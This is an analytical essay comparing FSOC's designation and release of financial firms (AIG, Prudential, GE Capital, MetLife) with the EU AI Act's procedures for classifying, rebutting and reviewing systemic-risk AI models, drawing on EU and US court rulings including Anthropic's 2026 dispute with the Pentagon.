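Even the members who favoured releasing AIG disagreed about designation. Janet Yellen, the Federal Reserve's chair, called the original decision to designate the company sensible (*Statement of Chair Janet L. Yellen*, 2017). Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, opposed designating individual companies at all.

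The result also depended on how to count the votes. A release needs two-thirds of the voting members "then serving", and one of the ten members had recused himself:

counting him: 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

leaving him out: 6 ÷ 9 = 66.7%

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin decided to leave him out. Other members asked for a vote, and a week later the Council backed Mnuchin by the same six votes to three, according to the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2017). Mnuchin's reading of the law is plausible, but a regulator should settle how it counts votes before a case depends on it.

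### Prudential's release after growing

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) acknowledged that some of Prudential's business had not changed materially since 2013, but it did find improvements. Prudential's assets had fallen from 11.6 to 9.7 times its equity (excluding accounts in which customers bear the investment risk), it held more liquid assets, and its home state of New Jersey had gained new powers to supervise the whole group. But the Council again relied heavily on a new analysis of how many customers would withdraw their money. Regulation Tomorrow's *The last SIFI falls* (2018) reported that the vote was unanimous ("SIFI" stands for systemically important financial institution).

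The law professor Jeremy Kress argues in *The Last SIFI* that Prudential's release from designation was unlawful. Its repo borrowing had grown by 45 percent and its derivatives by 37 percent. In Kress's view, the Council was treating the original designation as a mistake, which its procedures did not allow in a yearly review.

He also criticises the Council's evidence on withdrawals. The Council used AIG's experience in 2008, but an $85 billion government rescue had reassured AIG's customers. It used insurers that failed in the early 1990s, but those insurers were small and markets were stable. It also used a rating agency's model without knowing what data supported the model's assumptions.

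These criticisms of the evidence are persuasive, particularly because the Council itself admitted several of the weaknesses. Kress's claim that the Council "completely ignored" existing regulation seems overstated, since the decision describes New Jersey's new powers. His procedural argument is harder to judge. The Council had said only that reviews would "focus" on changes, and it would be unfair to keep a company designated because of an analysis that regulators no longer believed. But a regulator that releases a company for this reason should plainly admit its mistake and show what it was.

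Melvin Watt, the housing finance regulator, also objected to how the Council had assessed AIG and Prudential. It had designated them because of the harm their distress could cause, and never separately assessed whether the two firms' activities alone posed a threat, which is the other legal ground for designation. Watt still voted to release Prudential because he thought its activities would not justify designation either (Watt 2018, *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency*). A regulator can avoid this problem by checking every ground for designation before it releases a firm.

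### Does a way out make companies safer?

Jacob Lew, Mnuchin's predecessor, called designation "a two-way process" when the Council released GE Capital. The advocacy group Better Markets went further in *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016), saying the release proved that the Dodd-Frank Act was working as designed. On this view, a company can escape the extra duties by becoming less dangerous, which is what the regulator wanted.

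GE Capital's history fits this argument, but designation was not its only reason to shrink. GE said that the market had turned against finance companies that depended on wholesale funding, that buyers were paying good prices, and that it wanted to focus on its industrial businesses. The Federal Reserve did not finalise its stricter standards for GE Capital until July 2015, three months after GE announced the sale. The prospect of those standards may have influenced GE, but GE Capital had little experience of complying with them.

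The incentive to become safer also depends on how much designation costs. Kress cites Prudential's estimate that designation cost it $135 million a year in extra compliance. That is about 0.2 percent of its 2017 revenue, and no insurer would sell half its business to save that much. Higher capital requirements could have cost far more. But Kress thinks Prudential simply waited for a government that disliked designation, and this worked. Once companies expect waiting to work, they have little incentive to become safer.

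It would help if companies knew what they had to change. After GE Capital's release, the Bipartisan Policy Center asked whether another company would need to restructure as drastically, and found the question hard to answer because FSOC judges each case separately. In March 2026 FSOC proposed telling companies earlier. According to Debevoise, FSOC would identify remedial steps before designating a company and generally expect the company to deal with the risks within 180 days. That may be enough time to replace some short-term borrowing, but GE Capital needed more than a year to carry out its plan.

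Rules for ending a designation also need to prevent evasion. Under FSOC's guidance, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a financial company other than a bank inherits a designation if it buys most of a designated company's assets or liabilities, so a group cannot escape designation by moving its business into a new company. GE Capital reduced the risk by splitting its business among many buyers, so none of them inherited the designation.

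### Rebutting the presumption for an AI model

Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, a provider can contest a model's classification when it notifies the European Commission that the model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines allow the provider to argue either that the model does not match the most advanced models or that it does but poses no systemic risk. The provider has to supply evidence for either argument.

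To show that a model is less capable, the provider should send benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's design, size, training data, expected tools and anything else that affects its abilities. Compute still matters, so the case should be easier to make for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 10^26. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, so evidence that the model can't help with an attack would be more useful than evidence that it refuses to.

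The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons. Before rejecting them, it must give the provider a draft decision, access to the file and a chance to respond. Under Article 52(3), a model stays classified if the Commission rejects the arguments. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision.

A provider must keep meeting the duties while the Commission considers its claim. If a model passes the threshold on 1 March and the Commission accepts the provider's arguments on 1 September, the duties apply for those six months and end only when the provider learns of the decision. This rule is strict, but it removes any reason to submit a weak claim just to gain time.

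After acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was wrong or seriously incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria.

The main weakness is that notification usually comes before training starts, so if the finished model is much worse than expected, the best evidence of that comes too late. The Commission should allow a provider to add test results once training ends.

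### What L-Bank and ByteDance had to show

Two earlier cases suggest how EU courts might treat such claims. L-Bank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, had more than €30 billion of assets. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises euro area banks above that size unless "particular circumstances" make this inappropriate. L-Bank argued that it was low-risk and that German authorities could supervise it adequately.

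In *L-Bank v. ECB*, the EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2019. L-Bank had to show that German supervision would achieve the law's aims better than the ECB's, not just that it would be adequate. L-Bank did leave ECB supervision later in 2019, but only because legislators exempted it and similar German banks from the underlying banking rules.

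The other case concerned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a platform company that meets certain size thresholds is a "gatekeeper", with extra duties towards users and competitors. The thresholds include a market value of €75 billion, 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 yearly business users there. ByteDance met them but argued that most of its value came from outside Europe, that TikTok was challenging established rivals, and that its users also used other apps.

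In *ByteDance v. Commission* (2024), the General Court ruled against the company. It found that ByteDance's worldwide value showed it had the money to compete in Europe, and that TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram there. At this stage, ByteDance needed evidence strong enough to call the presumption clearly into question, though it did not have to disprove it completely. The company later appealed.

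The Commission has adopted nearly the same standard for AI models. A provider that denies its model has high-impact capabilities must present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that it does. Under the reasoning in *ByteDance*, the provider would have to compare the model's abilities directly with those of the leading models. It would not be enough to say that the model has few European customers or that competitors are larger. The Commission also already rejects the argument that a provider has good safeguards, which resembles L-Bank's claim to be a low-risk bank.

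Rebuttals can succeed even under such a high standard. When the Commission designated ByteDance in September 2023, it also accepted rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. The Digital Markets Act also lets the Commission open a fuller investigation when a company raises serious doubts. The AI guidelines describe no such intermediate stage, so the AI Office may have to either exempt a model or reject the claim when the evidence would justify only a closer look.

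### Reassessment after six months

Article 52(5) provides another way out for models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. A provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

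The AI Act lets a provider request a review every six months, twice as often as FSOC's yearly review, but FSOC has to review every designation even if the company does nothing. Relying on providers to ask suits a small AI Office, but it could leave a harmless model designated because its provider lacks the time or expertise to make a case.

The requirement for new reasons would rule out a release like Prudential's if the Commission had merely changed its mind about old evidence. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong should instead challenge it in court, normally within two months. It is less clear whether new evidence about an unchanged model would count as a new reason. If the Commission designated ESM3 and a later trial showed that the model gave attackers no useful help, it would be sensible to count that result, because otherwise nobody would have much incentive to run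 the trial.

Article 52(5) does not cover models classified because of their compute. If the provider of such a model fails to rebut the classification, or never tries, neither the Act nor the guidelines describe a later opportunity. The provider could argue that newer models have overtaken its own, so its model no longer has high-impact capabilities. But the model's compute would still trigger the presumption, and the Commission would have no set procedure for answering. This seems to be an oversight, since the provider may never get a new hearing, even years after its model passed the threshold, while providers of models that the Commission designated by judgement can seek one every six months.

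### What could a provider change?

By selling a business, GE Capital could separate it from the rest of the company's risks. But a model sold to another company would keep the same abilities. The closest equivalent to GE Capital's restructuring is to withdraw a model and delete every copy of its weights, which is impossible once the weights are public. If a provider only stops selling a model, it still has weights that someone could steal.

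A provider could also train a model to lose a dangerous ability. Whether this justifies lifting the designation depends on how easily someone could restore the ability. If a few days of fine-tuning would bring it back, the Commission should treat the change as a safeguard. If restoring it takes nearly as much work as developing it from scratch, the model itself has become less dangerous. The AI Office would need to test this by giving independent experts the model's weights and a realistic budget to try to restore the ability.

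If the Commission designated a model because of its reach, the provider could reduce dependence on it, for example by helping important customers set up working alternatives. GE Capital similarly reduced its links with large banks. Reducing dependence would not address the risk from a model that can help make a weapon.

The case for designating a model can change without any action by its provider. Better defences can make an old model less dangerous. When newer models overtake it, the legal basis for its classification weakens, but the model does not become less dangerous.

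### Automatic expiry or continued duties

The simplest solution would be for duties to expire after a fixed period, say two years. Providers could plan for this, and the AI Office would not have to track a growing number of old models. Many of those models would have few users by then.

The Office may not have time to examine every model. Suppose 40 models reach the end of their two years in the same year and the staff can examine only ten. Automatic expiry would release the other 30 from the rule unexamined, while continued duties would keep all 30 covered, including the harmless ones. Continued duties are the better default because missing a dangerous model is the more serious error.

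The duties do not all have to continue at full strength. A provider could test an old model less often if its abilities and use were stable. Protecting weights against theft makes no sense once they are released, although the provider can still report incidents and warn users. A provider that has deleted every copy of a model it never released should be free of the duties at once.

For other models, the Commission could offer every provider a review after two years, including those whose models it classified by compute. The AI Office would choose the tests and run them with the tools available at the time. If the model passed, the Commission would have to release it from designation within a fixed period, such as four months, or explain why not. Providers would then know what they had to show, as GE Capital largely did by 2016, and could not get out of designation just by waiting.

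## MetLife v. FSOC and court review of predicted risk

MetLife, a large US life insurer, was the only company to challenge its FSOC designation in court. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the Council to rescind the designation. No other court has ruled on a designation under Section 113, so her opinion is the best guide to what US judges might expect of a regulator that acts on predicted harm.

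### What FSOC predicted

FSOC reviewed MetLife at length before designating it. It told the company in July 2013 that it was under review, met with it 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. In December 2014, FSOC voted nine to one for designation. Its explanation ran to about 300 pages.

The Council relied only on the harm that MetLife's financial distress could cause, not on the company's activities as a separate ground. In its 2012 guidance, it had defined a threat to financial stability as damage to the financial system severe enough to hurt the broader economy significantly. It thought MetLife's distress could do such damage in two ways. Creditors, investors and trading partners could lose money they had entrusted to MetLife. MetLife might also have to sell assets quickly, which would push down prices and cause losses at other firms with similar holdings. The Council added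 that existing regulators could not prevent either outcome and that MetLife's complexity would make an orderly shutdown slow and uncertain.

Collyer could review only the quality of this reasoning, under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which she called highly deferential but "not toothless".

### Why the judge struck the designation down

One problem was that FSOC had not followed its own guidance, which sorted its analysis into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability were for assessing how much damage a company's distress could do. Leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation were for assessing how vulnerable the company was to distress. In MetLife's case, FSOC used all six to assess the potential damage and never assessed how vulnerable MetLife was.

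A US agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. FSOC's lawyers insisted that its policy had not changed, so they could hardly give reasons for changing it. The Council could have avoided this defeat by leaving vulnerability out of its original guidance. Bank supervisors leave vulnerability out of the G-SIB score, and no court has held that Section 113 itself requires FSOC to consider it.

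Collyer also found that FSOC had assumed serious damage without showing how it would happen. FSOC added up what others had at stake. Investors held $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements, for example, and FSOC said they "could sustain losses" without estimating how much. MetLife wanted FSOC to deduct $48.7 billion of collateral from this total. FSOC refused, arguing that lenders would sell the collateral and push down prices, so the danger would only move from one channel to the other.

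A small example shows what was missing. If a bank has lent $10 billion against $8 billion of bonds and recovers half of the rest, it loses $1 billion:

(10 − 8) × 0.5 = 1

FSOC's method would record an exposure of $10 billion, but as Collyer wrote, "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." The Council was right that selling the bonds could hurt others. If the sale lowered prices by 1 percent in a $200 billion market, holders would lose about $2 billion on paper. But that loss has to be calculated too, and FSOC quantified neither it nor the losses from the exposure itself.

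Collyer's remaining ground was that FSOC had deliberately ignored what designation would cost MetLife. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring costs when it decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary". Section 113 also uses the word "appropriate", but only for other "risk-related" factors. Collyer concluded that costs were related to risk because billions of dollars in new expenses could make MetLife more likely to get into financial trouble. FSOC argued that nobody could know the costs until the Federal Reserve had written its standards for insurers. She rejected this because FSOC had called costs irrelevant rather than postponing the question until then.

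The reasoning about costs is the weakest part of the opinion. If the costs of designation matter because they could weaken MetLife, FSOC should have to consider whether they would. It does not obviously follow that FSOC must consider whether designation does more harm than good, which is how Judge Collyer ended up framing the question.

### Did the court ask for too much precision?

FSOC had objected that MetLife's approach would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. The objection has force when the question is how likely a large insurer is to fail. Suppose that regulators had watched 20 such insurers for 50 years and none had failed. That makes 1,000 company-years. If the true chance of failure were 0.3 percent a year, a record this clean would still occur about one time in twenty:

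(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 5%

Even with half a century of good data, the regulators could not tell whether to expect a failure every 400 years or every 4,000. A court that insisted on a reliable probability would rule out designation for the rare disasters that Congress had in mind.

But Collyer did not read such a demand into the law. She held FSOC to a promise in its own guidance, and the guidance spoke of vulnerability, which a regulator can describe without a percentage. Her complaint about losses needs no probability of failure at all, because the estimate starts by assuming that MetLife is already in distress. FSOC could have supposed that holders of the $30.6 billion of securities would recover between 40 and 80 percent:

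30.6 × 0.2 ≈ $6 billion

30.6 × 0.6 ≈ $18 billion

It could then have compared that range with the holders' capital. The answer would have been rough, but a judge could have followed it.

The critics still have a point that panic is hard to quantify. FSOC argued that modest but widespread losses could lead many institutions to protect themselves in ways that destabilise markets. That happened in 2008, and no formula would have predicted the size of the effect. A regulator can support such a claim with past crises and several scenarios, but nobody knows how wide a range of outcomes Collyer would have accepted, because FSOC did not give her a range to consider.

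No higher court ruled on MetLife's designation. FSOC appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in October 2016, but after the change of government both sides asked it to dismiss the appeal, which it did in January 2018. Its 2017 decision in the same litigation concerned sealed court papers. Collyer's judgment therefore stands but does not bind other judges, and a designated company can sue either in Washington or where it has its head office. The government would also find it harder to defend its reading of the statute today, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws.

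### How EU courts would review the Commission

A company can challenge a European Commission decision in the General Court under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

If the Commission designates a model, the provider can sue because the decision is addressed to it. Anyone else must usually show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which since the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963 has meant that it affects them almost as specifically as it affects the addressee. A safety organisation contesting the Commission's refusal to designate a model would probably fail this test. Member states do not have to meet it, but they may have little interest in suing. Most lawsuits will therefore come from companies that want less regulation, and the AI Office will face more legal pressure not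 to designate models than to designate them.

Above 10^25 FLOP, where duties begin automatically, a provider has no decision to challenge until the Commission does something, such as rejecting a rebuttal.

Suing does not suspend a company's duties. The company can ask the court's president for a suspension, but this rarely achieves much. In September 2023, Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish an archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice lifted it six months later.

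On technical questions, the EU courts look for a "manifest error" and do not substitute their own assessment. Like the American test, this can be demanding in practice, though it sounds lenient. In *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a Commission decision to block a merger. The Commission had predicted that a maker of drinks cartons would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for plastic-bottle machines. The Court said judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough, and that it supports the conclusion. It thought this especially important for predictions that depend on a long chain of cause and effect.

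The Commission must also follow a fair procedure. Article 296 of the treaty requires it to give reasons that let the company understand the decision and the court review it. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the company has a right to see its file and to be heard before the Commission takes a measure against it. The AI Act adds rights borrowed from product-safety law, including at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is too urgent to wait. EU courts can annul a decision if the Commission failed to hear the company and the company might have defended itself better had it been heard.

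The precautionary principle gives the Commission more room than FSOC had. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned an antibiotic that Pfizer sold for animal feed, fearing that resistant bacteria would spread to people. An EU court upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), even though the EU's own scientific committee did not think the evidence justified it. The court held that public authorities can act before a danger is fully proved, but they need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and they cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk. If they disagree with their scientific advisers, they must give reasons of comparable scientific weight. This requirement is relevant if the Commission ever rejects an alert from its scientific panel, or designates a model that the panel considers harmless.

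The Commission must consider costs even when it acts as a precaution. In 2013 it restricted fipronil, a pesticide made by BASF, to protect bees. The General Court annulled most of those restrictions in *BASF Agro* (2018) because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting and not acting, as its own communication on precaution required. The MetLife case was very similar, because FSOC had also skipped part of its published method and ignored costs.

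### Zalando and Amazon

Two more recent cases concern designation by a numerical threshold. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users count as "very large", and their operators must assess systemic risks. The European Commission designated Amazon's store and the fashion retailer Zalando on this basis in April 2023, and both companies sued.

Zalando disputed the Commission's count of its users. The Act's platform rules cover the goods that other sellers offer on Zalando's site, but not the goods Zalando sells itself. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* explains that the company wanted customers who bought only from Zalando itself left out of the count. The Commission had counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando put the relevant figure at about 30 million. The General Court dismissed the case in September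 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025). Zalando could not tell which users had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission was entitled to treat all of them as having done so. The judges also rejected arguments based on legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality, as Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge* reports.

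Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that legislators had acted unlawfully by subjecting large marketplaces to these rules at all, partly because the rules restricted its freedom to run its business. The General Court rejected attempts by the Council, the Commission and a consumer organisation to have the case dismissed before it reached that question, according to Global Freedom of Expression (2026). Amazon then lost on the substance in November 2025 (the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025)). The court accepted that the duties could be expensive but found that legislators had made no manifest error in thinking that marketplaces of this size could pose systemic risks, for example by spreading illegal products.

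Both companies announced appeals. MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025) reports that Zalando still says that its curated shop poses no systemic risk and that the method for counting users is unclear. *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reports that Amazon told AFP it was disappointed.

The Commission did not have to prove in either case that the company's platform was dangerous. Legislators had already decided that size was enough, and EU courts give legislators a lot of freedom. Unlike Zalando and Amazon, an AI provider with a model over 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption, but it would face the kind of evidential burden that ByteDance failed to meet.

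Zalando's defeat also suggests that, in a dispute over training compute, a provider may have to accept the higher total if it cannot separate the compute that counts from the compute that does not, such as compute spent on discarded experiments. Keeping records that separate the two would cost less than a lawsuit.

### The Anthropic rulings

The only court rulings so far on the designation of a leading AI developer come from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to drop contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

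Anthropic won *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where the judge called the government's evidence slim. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The government first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, then backed away from that argument. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

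Officials' behaviour did not fit that claim either. Days before the designation, the Secretary of War had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and his department kept negotiating with the company afterwards. The judge ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair procedure, misapplied the law and acted arbitrarily. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

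A month later, Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the designation. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks, and the dispute over contract terms had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed in an ongoing military operation. The majority also considered it fair that Anthropic received notice and a chance to respond after the designation.

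On free speech, the majority concluded that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The judges reasoned that the Pentagon had known the company's views for years and had still given it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) notes that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not address the free speech question because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

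The ruling's critics focus mainly on that disagreement about the statute. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" or otherwise manipulate a product to spy on, deny or disrupt its use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what counts as a risk.

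On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, preferably by the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the required notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. The full court has overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. If it rehears the case, it will normally set aside the September judgment first.

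### Why national security cases are a poor guide

Even if the September ruling is upheld, it would not help a safety regulator much. The Pentagon was deciding what to buy and what its contractors could use in its systems, and courts rarely force a government to keep a supplier it distrusts. A safety designation, by contrast, regulates a company's dealings with everyone else.

The judges were also reluctant to interfere during a war. In April they refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The statute allows the government to delay notice for urgent national security reasons. Neither Section 113 nor the EU's AI Act was written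 for such conditions.

The Pentagon's designation reflected a worry that Claude would refuse an instruction, while a safety regulator worries mainly that a model will carry out a dangerous one. An agency designating a model for safety reasons therefore could not simply reuse the Pentagon's evidence about built-in restrictions, which would more often count in the model's favour.

A US government might present an ordinary safety designation as a national security measure so that courts review it less strictly. Some designations would deserve that treatment, such as one for a model that helps people build biological weapons. The California ruling shows that the label does not always work, particularly when officials' actions contradict their stated fears. The European Commission could not easily use this approach, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. It would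 have to rely on the deference that EU judges ordinarily show to complex technical assessments.

### Designating a model below 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company sells a language model that is unusually good at hacking and was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Office switches off the model's safeguards and gives it 40 confidential attack tasks. The model completes 22, compared with 24 for the best model on the market and 6 for a typical model of its size. The Commission wants to designate it as equivalent to the most advanced models.

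The weakest decision would give only the model's score and number of users, and state that the model "could enable serious attacks". A judge who applied Collyer's reasoning would object that the decision resembles FSOC's list of exposures. The General Court would probably ask, as in *Tetra Laval*, whether the evidence supported each step from a test score to harm in the EU market.

A better decision would start with the test's uncertainty. The model's score of 22 out of 40 is 55 percent, but with so few tasks the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The model is clearly better than the typical model, which scores 15 percent. It is much less clear that it equals the leader, which scores 60 percent, because the leader could plausibly be anywhere from 27 points better to 17 points worse. With 400 tasks, the margin for each model would shrink to about 5 points. The Commission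 should run the larger test before it uses the word "equivalent", and publish the margin whatever the result.

It would then need to connect the score to damage. Independent security experts might estimate that 1,000 attackers a year would try to use the model, and that it would raise their chance of success from 2 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. That means 10 to 30 additional successful attacks. If each cost its victims between €0.5 million and €5 million, the total would be:

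low estimate: 10 × €0.5 million = €5 million a year

high estimate: 30 × €5 million = €150 million a year

These numbers are invented, and real estimates would have ranges just as wide. A court can still learn much more from such numbers than from the word "could", because the provider can challenge each assumption and the Commission can defend it.

The same calculation should include costs. If the duties cost the provider €4 million a year and prevented half of the damage, the benefit would be between €2.5 million and €75 million, so the Commission could not prove that the benefit exceeded the cost. It should not have to prove this, because Collyer faulted FSOC for refusing to consider costs at all, and *Pfizer* allows precaution when the science is unsettled. The Commission would need to explain why it chose to act when the cost might exceed the benefit, and whether a lighter measure would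 be enough. The second point would be difficult for the Commission because Article 55 offers no lighter set of duties.

| Part of the record | Under Collyer's reasoning | In the EU courts |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Follow them, or admit and explain a change | Follow them, or justify the departure |
| Evaluations | Explain how the results lead to serious damage | Show that the evidence is reliable and supports the conclusion |
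| Uncertainty | No exact probability, but a reasoned estimate | A thorough scientific assessment; more than a hypothetical risk |
| Costs | Consider them before deciding | Keep the burden proportionate to the risk |

FSOC lost partly because it had publicly committed to more than it was prepared to do (first row). The Commission would do better to publish a method that promises only what it can deliver than to publish as little as possible, because Annex XIII already leaves companies guessing. For example, it could commit to testing a model against the current leaders and estimating the harm if someone misuses it, without promising to calculate how likely misuse is.

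Keeping attack tasks secret could also conflict with the provider's right to see the evidence. But a task is useless for future tests once developers can train on it. The Commission could give the provider its scores, the testing method and a few sample tasks, and let an independent expert examine the rest. If it withheld everything, it might lose the case for violating the provider's right to be heard, even if the court accepted its technical argument.

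### The advantage of a number

Now suppose the same model had used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would not need any of this evidence, because the presumption would apply. The provider might dispute the count, and a 30 percent error could put the true figure as low as 8.4 × 10^24. If the count proved accurate, the provider would have to show that its model was clearly weaker than the leaders.

The 40-task test would now work against the provider. A result of 55 percent against 60 percent is too imprecise to prove whether the two models are equally capable. This uncertainty counts against the Commission below the threshold, where it must prove that they are, and against the provider above it, where the provider must prove that they are not. If nobody can yet measure an ability well, the outcome may therefore depend on which side of the threshold the model falls.

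This gives the Commission a legal reason to lower the threshold if small models keep becoming more capable. It could justify one change with general evidence about the state of the art, instead of defending a separate prediction about every model. But it should not expect as much freedom as legislators had in the Amazon case. A provider newly covered by the lower threshold could probably challenge the amendment directly, and the judges would check whether the Commission had stayed within its power under Article 51(3).
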